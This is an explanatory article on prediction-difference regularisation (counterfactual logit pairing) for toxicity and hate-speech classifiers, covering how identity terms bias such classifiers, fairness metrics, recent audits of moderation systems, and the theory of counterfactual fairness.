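# Prediction-difference regularisation: training classifiers to give the same output when sensitive terms are masked

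## What the technique does and how its effect is measured

Prediction-difference regularisation trains a text classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, to depend less on words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". These words are called sensitive terms (many papers write "identity terms"). The classifiers in this literature mostly detect toxicity or hate speech in online comments. During training, the method makes a copy of a text with a sensitive term masked, removed or swapped. The text and its copy form a pair, and the method adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on the two.

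A toxicity classifier from Google shows the problem that the method addresses. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional neural network on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Yet it was a good classifier by the usual measure, with an AUC (the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one) of about 0.96.

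### Where the association comes from

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data. They counted how often 51 identity terms appeared in comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments, and "heterosexual" was slightly less common.

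Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, used the same data to measure how often comments containing a given term are toxic. Of the 868 comments that contain "gay", 57.4% are toxic, compared with 9.6% of the whole set. The odds of a toxic label are therefore about thirteen times as high for comments with that word as for the whole set. Training rewards correct predictions, so the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

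A neural network could in principle learn that the word matters only in certain contexts. Dixon and colleagues argue that it doesn't because the data contain too few harmless uses to force the distinction. Zhang and colleagues counted about 370 such comments out of nearly 160,000. Dixon and colleagues tested their explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the share of toxic texts among those containing the worst-affected terms would match the share in the rest of the data. On a test set built from templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", the average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The differences are small, but they support the view that the imbalance is at fault and not merely the amount of data.

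*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible causes of the imbalance: the make-up of the online user pool, the labellers' biases, and the way researchers pick comments to label. Zhang and colleagues treat the imbalance formally as selection bias. They imagine an ideal body of text in which the label Y is independent of the sensitive term Z, so that Q(Y|Z) = Q(Y). The real dataset is then a sample from this ideal, and a comment's chance of selection depends on both its label and its term. Under those assumptions, weighting each training example by Q(y)/P(y|z), where Q describes the ideal and P the real dataset, recovers the ideal. With the overall toxic rate of 9.6% as Q, a harmless comment containing "gay" would count about 2.1 times and a toxic one about 0.17 times.

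This account assumes the labels are correct. If raters marked harmless comments as toxic because of the word itself, the weights would reduce those labels' influence without correcting them. Prediction-difference regularisation acts on the classifier's output, so it doesn't require a theory of how the imbalance arose, but its user has to judge that the output should stay the same when the term changes.

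### The penalty

A classifier of this kind first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the logit z into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3.9 becomes 0.98 and a logit of −3.9 becomes 0.02. Training adjusts the network's internal weights so as to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that penalises something other than wrong answers. Here the whole objective is:

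total loss = ordinary loss + λ × prediction difference

The penalty weight λ sets how much the prediction difference counts in the training loss. At λ = 0, training is ordinary, and higher values push the two outputs in each pair closer together. Garg and colleagues measure the prediction difference as the absolute difference between the two logits, but other versions use different measures.

Suppose that "Some people are straight", from the earlier example, is in the training set with the label non-toxic. The network already gives it a toxicity score of 0.02, so its ordinary loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is only 0.02, and ordinary training on this sentence would change the weights very little. The paired sentence, "Some people are gay", has a logit 7.8 higher. With λ = 1, the penalty therefore adds 7.8 to the loss, and nearly all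 of this example's effect on the weights now comes from the difference between the two sentences. This happens even if the training set contains no harmless sentences about gay people.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is zero whether both sentences score 0.02 or both score 0.98. The ordinary loss has to move the shared score towards the right answer.

*Blindness*, one of two older remedies that start from the same list of terms, replaces every listed term with one common token, both in training and in use. The classifier can then detect that a group is mentioned but not which one, so swapping one listed word for another cannot change the output. This is a drawback where the difference between the terms matters. Blindness also fails on swaps that involve more than one word, as in Garg and colleagues' pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

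*Counterfactual augmentation* leaves the words in place and adds swapped copies of the training examples, each with the original label. For example, it would add "Some people are gay" as a second non-toxic example. This pushes the scores of both sentences towards the same label, but the loss has no term for the difference between them, and there is no λ to increase to bring them closer. A classifier trained this way can label both sentences correctly and still score one well above the other.

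The literature has no single name for the penalty, so anyone searching for it has to try all of the following terms. Garg and colleagues call their version *counterfactual logit pairing* (CLP), after an earlier method for making classifiers robust to deliberately altered inputs. "Counterfactual" refers to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction would have been the same had the protected attribute been different. Google distributes the method under that name with TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Related work uses the terms *explanation regularisation*, which penalises the importance a classifier gives to a word, and *occlusion*, which measures that importance by hiding the word. For language models the usual term is *consistency training*.

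### Measures that compare pairs

The most direct measure is Garg and colleagues' counterfactual token fairness gap, called the *token fairness gap* here. For one text x, it is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped copies x′, where f is the predicted probability. For a dataset, it is the average of these gaps over every text that contains a listed term. Garg and colleagues compute it only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), because a swap in a short text is more likely to leave a sensible sentence. They also compute it separately for toxic and non-toxic texts.

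Their baseline network, trained without any penalty, gave four versions of the same sentence the scores 0.98 for "gay", 0.02 for "straight", 0.28 for "Jewish" and 0.46 for "Muslim". Taking "Some people are gay" as the original and swapping in the other three terms gives:

| Swap | New score | Difference from 0.98 | Class changes at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay → straight | 0.02 | 0.96 | yes |
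| gay → Jewish | 0.28 | 0.70 | yes |
| gay → Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52 | yes |

The mean gap for this sentence is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.73. This is an extreme case, as the same network had an average gap of 0.140 over the non-toxic comments that Garg and colleagues used for evaluation.

A second measure, illustrated by the last column of the table, is how often changing the sensitive term flips the predicted class from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, a guide to Google's evaluation tool, defines the *flip rate* as the probability of such a change. In the example, all three swaps flip the class.

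Scores can differ widely without the classification flipping. If "Some people are Muslim" is the original, the differences are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.18, a mean of 0.38, but only the swap to "gay" crosses the threshold. The other two swaps leave the sentence classified as non-toxic. The flip rate also depends on the threshold chosen. According to TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, an early version of Perspective API, Google's public toxicity scorer, gave "I am a lesbian" 0.51 and "I am a man" 0.2. That pair flips at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, though the difference is 0.31 either way. The flip rate is more useful for a website that deletes comments above a fixed score, and the gap is more useful for one that sorts comments by score for human review.

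Neither measure requires labelled texts, so both are easy to compute. Without labels, however, neither can detect a useless classifier. For example, a classifier that returns 0.3 for every input has a gap of zero and no flips.

### Measures that compare groups

For that reason, researchers also report error rates on labelled comments. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of non-toxic comments that it does not flag. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, and the false positive rate is 1 − TNR.

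Researchers look for bias by computing these rates separately for comments that mention different groups. If a classifier let through 95% of the harmless comments that mention Christians and 80% of those that mention Muslims, the TNR gap between the two terms would be 0.15. Garg and colleagues average such gaps over all pairs of terms. Dixon and colleagues instead sum the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and do the same for false negatives. Their sums grow with the number of terms, so they are not comparable between studies that use different lists.

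Two standards from the wider study of fairness say which of these quantities ought to be equal. *Equalised odds*, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the group A once the true label Y is given:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In a toxicity classifier, equalised odds means equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates across groups, so the TPR and TNR gaps measure how far the classifier is from meeting it. *Demographic parity* ignores the true label and requires the classifier to flag the same share of comments for every group. As *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) points out, this rules out a perfect classifier whenever the label correlates with the group. In the Wikipedia comments, for example, a classifier that reproduced every label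 would flag 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" and 9.6% of comments overall. It would fully satisfy equalised odds but fall far short of demographic parity. Work on toxicity has therefore mostly used equalised odds.

The difference between group measures and pair measures is important for interpreting the recent audits. A group measure, such as an error gap, compares different comments by different people, so a gap may arise because comments about one group are harder to judge. A pair measure avoids this problem by swapping only the sensitive term in a sentence.

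### Whether current systems still react to sensitive terms

A small classifier trained today in the ordinary way still makes more errors on comments that mention certain groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on 160,000 comments from news sites. The overall AUC was 0.940 and the error rate was 5.35%. But the error rate was 16.5 percentage points higher on comments that mention gay or lesbian people than on comments that mention no group, and 9.3 points higher on comments that mention Muslims. The largest gap, 19.9 points, was for comments that mention white people. The AUC for separating harmless comments about gay or lesbian people from toxic comments that mention no group was only 0.801, which suggests over-flagging. These group comparisons use small samples (129 test comments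 for gay and lesbian people) and cannot show how much of the gap comes from the word itself.

Developers of language models use similar classifiers as pretraining filters, which discard text before a model trains on it, and as guardrails, which screen prompts and answers once the model is in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. All three guardrails flagged sentences with transgender mentions more often than sentences with cisgender mentions: 38.1% against 21.5% for Meta's Llama-Guard, 48.1% against 33.0% for MD-Judge, and 68.3% against 43.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men (30.1% against 19.4% for Llama-Guard). Results for the filters varied more: Shutterstock, a list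 of sexual vocabulary, matched 76.8% of the transgender sentences and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. A list of slurs matched slightly more of the cisgender sentences, and two trained classifiers flagged both groups at nearly the same rate.

Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). The sample was deliberately weighted towards sentences that the systems classified differently, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary web text.

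The group figures also need careful reading, because they come only from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and the researchers compared real sentences instead of swapping terms. For example, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences with Central American mentions, against 26.2% for other regions. But the Shutterstock list matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained a word from a sexual vocabulary, and Llama-Guard may well have flagged them for that word. The audit is good evidence that text about some groups is filtered out more often, but weaker evidence that the group's name is the cause.

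Swap tests come closer to showing whether a sensitive term itself changes the score. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google (which had two). They paired neutral terms for marginalised groups with their dominant counterparts, making 34 pairs, and swapped them in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every sample and on every service. For several other groups the effect was small, and terms for Latinx people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The effects were larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones because the sigmoid flattens near 1, so a sensitive term can raise the score only slightly when the rest of the sentence has already pushed it close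 to 1.

The newest swap test, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026), gave four large language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with seven groups. The models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) all come from Chinese developers, and each had a balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, above 0.95. Over-flagging, the fault in the 2018 classifier, largely disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. For example, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people in the full test set and at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of its 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups.

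The remaining difference was in the opposite direction. Changing only the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A penalty on the absolute difference between the two outputs would count this case the same way as the case of "gay" and "straight". When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

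## How the penalty relates to counterfactual fairness

The swap tests and the penalty are both based on the idea that a classifier's output should not depend on which group a sentence names. Counterfactual fairness, which comes from the study of cause and effect, is a broader requirement. A classifier can give the same score to both sentences in every listed pair and still violate it, because changing a word in a text is a much smaller change than changing a person's group.

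### The original definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a causal model. It contains a protected attribute A, other observable facts X, and background factors U that nobody observes and that nothing in the model causes. A set of equations computes each observable variable from its causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and attribute a,

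P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction that the person would have received with the attribute set to a′. Both sides use the same person's actual data, so the comparison is between a person and their own counterfactual version, not between two people from different groups.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps:

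1. Infer the background factors U from what is known about the person ("abduction").
2. Set the attribute to a′ ("action").
3. Recompute everything that the attribute affects, and then the prediction ("prediction").

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, suppose a driver's preference for red is X = U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. A driver with A = 1 and X = 5 must have U = 3. Setting A to 0 with U unchanged gives X = 3. An insurer that sets prices by X alone would base this driver's price on 5 in the actual world and 3 in the counterfactual one, so race affects the price even though the insurer never uses it directly. A price based on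 X − 2A, which equals U, is the same in both worlds.

In this example, the unfairness comes from ignoring the attribute and disappears when the predictor uses it. More generally, Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly.

### What a word swap leaves out

Garg and colleagues replace the causal model with a list of terms. For a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of copies made by swapping a listed term for another one. A classifier f satisfies *counterfactual token fairness* with tolerance ε if

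|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

The token fairness gap averages these differences, whereas the condition limits each one. An average gap of 0.02 could mean that every pair differs by 0.02, or that 2% of pairs differ by 1 and the rest not at all. The penalty is also averaged over the training texts, so it encourages token fairness but does not guarantee it for any particular text.

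To see how this differs from Kusner and colleagues' definition, divide a text into the sensitive term W and the remaining words R. Suppose that the group A determines the term and also influences the remaining words, together with background factors U. The actual text is then W(a), R(a, U), and the two conditions compare it with different alternatives:

| Condition | Alternative text | Example, starting from "Christians go to church" |
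|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | W(a′), R(a′, U) | "Jews go to temple" |
| Token fairness | W(a′), R(a, U) | "Jews go to church" |

Swapping a token applies the second of Kusner and colleagues' steps to one word but doesn't recompute the rest of the sentence. A classifier whose output depends on "temple" but not on "Christians" or "Jews" would therefore pass the token test and fail the counterfactual one. Another classifier might give "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" the same score but score the unusual combination "Jews go to church" differently, and so fail only the token test. The two conditions are equivalent only if the group doesn't influence the remaining words. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is more limited and implies a simple causal model of how text is produced.

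Recomputing the rest of a text would require equations for how the writer produces text. These equations exist for language models, which choose each token partly at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that changes an earlier token in a model's output and regenerates the rest with the same random draws. The paper uses this method to look for bias in the model's writing. Nobody has such equations for comments written by people, so a word swap is a practical substitute.

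### The group in the text and the group of the author

In Kusner and colleagues' definition, the attribute belongs to the person the system makes a decision about. A decision about a comment affects at least two parties, the author and the people it mentions. Swapping the term in "My neighbour is gay" shows whether the classifier treats comments about gay and straight neighbours alike, but not whether it treats gay and straight authors alike.

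An author's group can influence the dialect, spelling and topic of a text that contains no listed term. For such a text, Φ(x) is empty, so the classifier satisfies token fairness whatever score it gives. A classifier that flags every comment in a particular dialect could therefore satisfy token fairness.

Garg and colleagues mention earlier work by Landeiro and Culotta that does deal with the author. Their method adds an attribute such as the author's gender as an input during training, then averages the predictions over its possible values when the classifier is used. Averaging removes the direct effect of the attribute, but other features may still carry information about it. *CAFP* (2026), which averages a trained classifier's predictions over both values of a binary attribute, proves that the result satisfies demographic parity if the two groups are equally large and the attribute is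 independent of all other features. On real data, where features usually do depend on the attribute, averaging typically reduced the disparity without eliminating it.

### The objection to treating race as a switch

Some critics reject the second step of the calculation, changing the attribute, when the attribute is race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that measuring "the effect of race" requires two people, or two versions of one person, who are identical except for race. But if race is a social construction, it consists of social relations and meanings, and it has shaped a person's schooling, neighbourhood and health care since birth. It also shapes how others interpret qualifications, so an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a White applicant because of the history of segregated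 schools. On her account, changing only race means reducing it to outward signs such as skin colour, which misrepresents what race is.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, raise a related difficulty, although they defend the use of counterfactual fairness. They imagine a court assessing the risk that Bob, a Black defendant, will reoffend, and ask what else would be different if Bob were White. He might have been born to different parents, who were White, or his own parents might have been White. In either case, his parents might have lived in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Each choice gives different facts for recomputing the prediction.

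Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not people's identities. This answers the complaint that the change is ill-defined, since replacing "gay" with "straight" in a given sentence produces exactly one new sentence, but it does not answer the point about the diploma. The rest of a sentence can also change meaning when the sentence names another group, as in asymmetric pairs, and then equal scores may be wrong.

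Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies, in which researchers send out matched applicants or CVs, can be evidence of discrimination. She thinks this is because people already agree that applicants with those qualifications deserve equal treatment. The penalty depends on the same kind of judgement, because its user has to decide which pairs should score alike.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests by clarifying what they change. He discusses a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with typically Black or White names. In his analysis, the experiment manipulates a *signal* of race, not race itself. It works only if employers take the name as a reliable sign of race, so the researchers left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American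 but which survey respondents did not perceive that way. This supports using word swaps to test how a classifier treats the people a text mentions. It gives less support to using them to test how a classifier treats authors, because the word "gay" in a comment is a poor signal of who wrote it.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a different answer. It treats race as a high-level description of many lower-level facts, much as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. Changing race then always means changing some of those facts, and the researcher has to state which ones. Whoever writes a list of word swaps faces the same choice when deciding whether turning "Christians" into "Jews" should also turn "church" into "temple".

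Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extended the objection to the common practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, dismisses the argument that race cannot be a cause because it is complex, calling it an "old favorite zombie". This debate matters less for the penalty itself than for the claim that the resulting classifier is counterfactually fair, because a word swap is well-defined whether or not race is a cause.

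### What invariance implies about groups

Counterfactual fairness has consequences that researchers can check in ordinary labelled data, even though nobody can observe how a text would have read if the group had been different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives these consequences. It calls a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text that would have resulted had Z been z. When Z is a protected attribute, this amounts to counterfactual fairness. The definition covers every change that Z would have caused in the text, not just a changed word.

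An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Whether its scores still differ between groups depends on how the labels came about, particularly on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Suppose a shop wants to predict how many "helpful" votes Y a product review will receive, and the review's sentiment Z should not affect the prediction. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. Suppose also that sentiment and votes are correlated only through the type of product, because books tend to get positive reviews and book buyers vote more often. A feature such as writing quality, which influences only the votes, is then unrelated to sentiment. A predictor f(X) that relies on it will give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores, so f(X) is independent of Z, which is the definition of demographic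 parity.

Suppose a classifier predicts a film's star rating Y from a written review, and the film's genre Z should not matter. The label causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion before writing. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films, their reviews will contain more praise, and even an invariant predictor will give them higher scores on average. But among reviews with the same rating, its scores have the same distribution for every genre, so f(X) is independent of Z given Y, as equalised odds requires.

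Equalised odds also follows when the text causes the label, provided two conditions hold. The link between Z and Y must come from selection, meaning that a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and Y. The link must also be "purely spurious", meaning that once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains all the text's remaining information about the label.

Toxicity data may well fit this case. Raters read a comment before they label it, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the link between label and sensitive term to selection. If they are right and the link is purely spurious, a counterfactually fair toxicity classifier satisfies equalised odds. But if the link came from a common cause, such as a forum that discussed gay people more often and also had stricter raters, the classifier would satisfy demographic parity instead. The two standards generally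 conflict, so anyone using the theorem has to know how the data arose.

Anthis and Veitch tested the selection case on census income data, with an artificial protected attribute and a deliberately biased sample. Their counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.002 of equalised odds but missed demographic parity by 0.132. It was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased sample (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on data without the selection bias (86.6% against 85.7%). This agrees with their proof that, when selection on the label causes the bias and the overall share of each label stays the same, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the best predictor on the unbiased data. Because they built the bias to match their assumptions, the experiment illustrates the theorem but cannot show how often real data meet its conditions.

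### Why group measures cannot prove invariance

The converse of the theorem does not hold, so measuring equalised odds cannot establish that a classifier is counterfactually fair. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this even with only two yes-or-no variables, a group Z and a decision Y.

Suppose that half of each group gets a "yes". In one possible population, half the people would get a "yes" whichever group they belonged to, and the other half would always get a "no". In another, half the people would get a "yes" only if they were in group 1, and the other half only if they were in group 0. Changing anyone's group would reverse their decision in the second population but not in the first. These reversals cancel out in the totals, so the observable data are the same in both cases.

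More generally, if a share p of each group gets a "no", the probability that a person's decision would stay the same is 1 − 2p + 2λ, where λ is the share of people who would get a "no" whichever group they were in. We can measure p from the data, but λ could be anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. For p = 0.5, the probability of an unchanged decision can be anything from 0 to 1. Fawkes and Evans prove that adding more variables doesn't help, because no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change.

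Anthis and Veitch nevertheless prove that counterfactual fairness and equalised odds are equivalent in the selection case. Their proof relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that causal effects do not cancel exactly. This excludes the population in which every decision reverses, which depends on such a cancellation. Faithfulness is often reasonable for natural processes, but it is harder to defend for a classifier trained to equalise group rates, because training can produce the cancellation. Silva makes this point about predictors built to satisfy demographic parity.

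Fawkes and Evans also found that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that use nothing the attribute affects. If an author's group influences everything in a comment, the only counterfactually fair classifier therefore gives every comment the same score. Token fairness avoids this result because swapping a term leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and the classifier can still use that text. This narrower condition can also be checked without inference from group statistics, since anyone with access to the classifier can run it on both members of a pair.

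### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed a much closer connection. If they were right, the causal model would add almost nothing to a comparison of group rates. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, rejected the claim. Their disagreement concerns three steps.

**The background factors are independent of the protected attribute.** Rosenblatt and Witter infer this from the usual causal diagrams, in which neither the factors nor the attribute has a cause. Silva accepts this independence for the simplest diagram, where the predictor depends only on the background factors.

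If a counterfactually fair predictor depends only on factors that have the same distribution in each group, its predictions also have the same distribution in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Silva agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this simplest case, but not in general. Kusner and colleagues' definition also allows a predictor to use causes of the attribute. For example, if a person's own race is protected but their mother's is not, a predictor may use the mother's race. Its predictions will not change when the person's race changes, but they can still differ on average between racial groups.

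**A predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial change.** Rosenblatt and Witter treat the predictor's output as the estimate of the background factor. This estimate meets the independence requirement because the output has the same distribution in each group. A new predictor that returns the estimate gives the same output when the attribute changes. Silva replies that calling a computed number a background factor does not make it the factor that produced the person's features.

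Silva's counterexample uses a predictor that scores people relative to their own group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test results are normally distributed with an average of 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above their group's average. These scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

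Someone in group 0 with a result of 80 has a score of 2. Had they been in group 1, their expected score would be 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two worlds. The predictor is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1, because the score stays at 2, but not if ρ is 0.5, because the expected score falls to 1. We cannot estimate ρ from any data, because we never observe anyone in both worlds.

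Silva's objection to the claim of equivalence depends on whether the causal model comes before the predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they start with a predictor and then build a causal model of their choice around it. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the model is given and is supposed to describe how the world works, so the objection succeeds. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction still supports a warning that a claim of counterfactual fairness adds little to a claim of demographic parity if the developer can choose the causal model after building the predictor.

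Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a stricter form of parity in their model, where a student's features depend on gender, an underlying ability V and random noise. A predictor is counterfactually fair in this model exactly when its predictions have the same distribution for each gender *among students with the same ability*.

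Ordinary demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups have high ability, and a college admits only the high-ability applicants from one group and only the low-ability applicants from the other. It admits 50% of each group, but applicants of the same ability get opposite decisions depending on their group.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that ability is independent of gender and that it can be recovered exactly from the observed features and gender. Generali Lince and colleagues also define the counterfactual differently, drawing new random noise after changing the student's gender instead of keeping the student's own noise. The unknown correlation in Silva's example then no longer matters, because the comparison is with a fresh draw at the same ability. For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent of ability might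 be the hostility an author meant to express, which no standard dataset records.

### Token fairness and equalised odds can each hold without the other

Garg and colleagues show that token fairness and equalised odds are logically independent, using two terms that never appear in the same kind of context. To make their argument concrete, suppose that in the test data "Muslim" appears only in comments about religion and "gay" only in comments about marriage. Consider two classifiers:

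- Classifier A labels every real comment correctly, but flags any comment in which "Muslim" appears in a discussion of marriage or "gay" in a discussion of religion.
- Classifier B ignores both words. It labels comments about religion correctly and flags every comment about marriage.

| | TNR, "Muslim" | TNR, "gay" | TPR, both terms | Equalised odds | Token fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 | 1 | holds | fails |
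| Classifier B | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails | holds |

Classifier A's fault does not appear in the error rates because the test data contain none of the combinations that trigger it, though a swap test reveals it. Classifier B passes every swap test but wrongly flags all harmless comments that mention gay people, because it relies on the topic that accompanies the word.

Classifier B is consistent with Veitch and colleagues' theorem. If the group influences the topic, changing the group would change the topic and therefore the score, so the classifier is invariant to the swap but not counterfactually invariant in their sense. The penalty cannot correct this, because Classifier B already has a prediction difference of zero on every pair.

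## Choosing the terms and making the masked text

The penalty applies only to the pairs that the user builds. To build them, the user decides which words count as sensitive terms and what to replace them with.

### Hand-made lists and lexicons

The simplest list is one that researchers write themselves. Garg and colleagues took 47 single words and three two-word phrases from Dixon and colleagues. They trained with 35 of the single words and kept the other terms for testing.

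A list this short is easy to read and criticise, but some of its words may hardly occur in the data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) used only 17 of the 50 terms, those that occur at least 30 times in both toxic and non-toxic comments. Rare terms are a bigger problem for masking than for swapping, because masking needs a real comment that contains the term, whereas a swap can put the term into any comment that names another group.

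At the other extreme, *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) provides a lexicon of 15,123 entries, drawn from United Nations population tables, glossaries by LGBTQ organisations and similar sources. The lexicon is this large partly because about two thirds of its entries are compounds such as "trans folks". Coverage is uneven, with 13,762 entries on race, nationality or ethnicity, 1,046 on sexual orientation or gender, and only 355 on religion. The most useful part of the lexicon is its labels, which show whether a term can be pejorative and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity. The first label helps users set insults aside for separate treatment.

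### Lists taken from a trained model

A list can also start from the words a classifier already relies on. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression, which gives each word a single weight, on posts from the social network Gab. They took the words with the largest weights for hate speech and picked 25 that identify a group.

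The resulting list closely reflects the data. It includes "muslim", "jews", "gay" and "black", but also "democrat", "race" and "religion", which do not name protected groups. Many terms have no counterpart on the list. For example, it has "women" but not "men", and "homosexual" but not "heterosexual". This does little harm when masking, because the list contains the words that most need attention, but it makes swapping harder. The list also depends on the source, as only 10 of the 25 words were among the top features for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

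A neural network's reaction to a word depends on the context, so a single weight per word cannot describe it. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a particular prediction. The software runs the classifier on unlabelled text and averages each word's scores over all its occurrences, so a rare word can rank high if it matters whenever it appears. Crowdworkers or ChatGPT then assign each top-ranked word to one of the nine characteristics that the UK Equality Act protects, or to none. In a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, 23% of the most predictive words belonged to a protected category.

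Because the search needs no labels, a developer can repeat it whenever the vocabulary of a forum changes. But somebody still has to carry out the second step and decide which influential words should not be influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) applied explanation methods to tweets that a hate speech classifier had misclassified. Apart from known hate terms, the most important tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Only "white" names a group, and in many of the tweets it may have been part of the insult "white trash".

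### Words with several meanings

A program that searches for listed words will find "black" both in "a black woman", where it refers to race, and in "a black car", where it refers to colour. Garg and colleagues noted that this problem can produce illogical substitutions and left it for future work.

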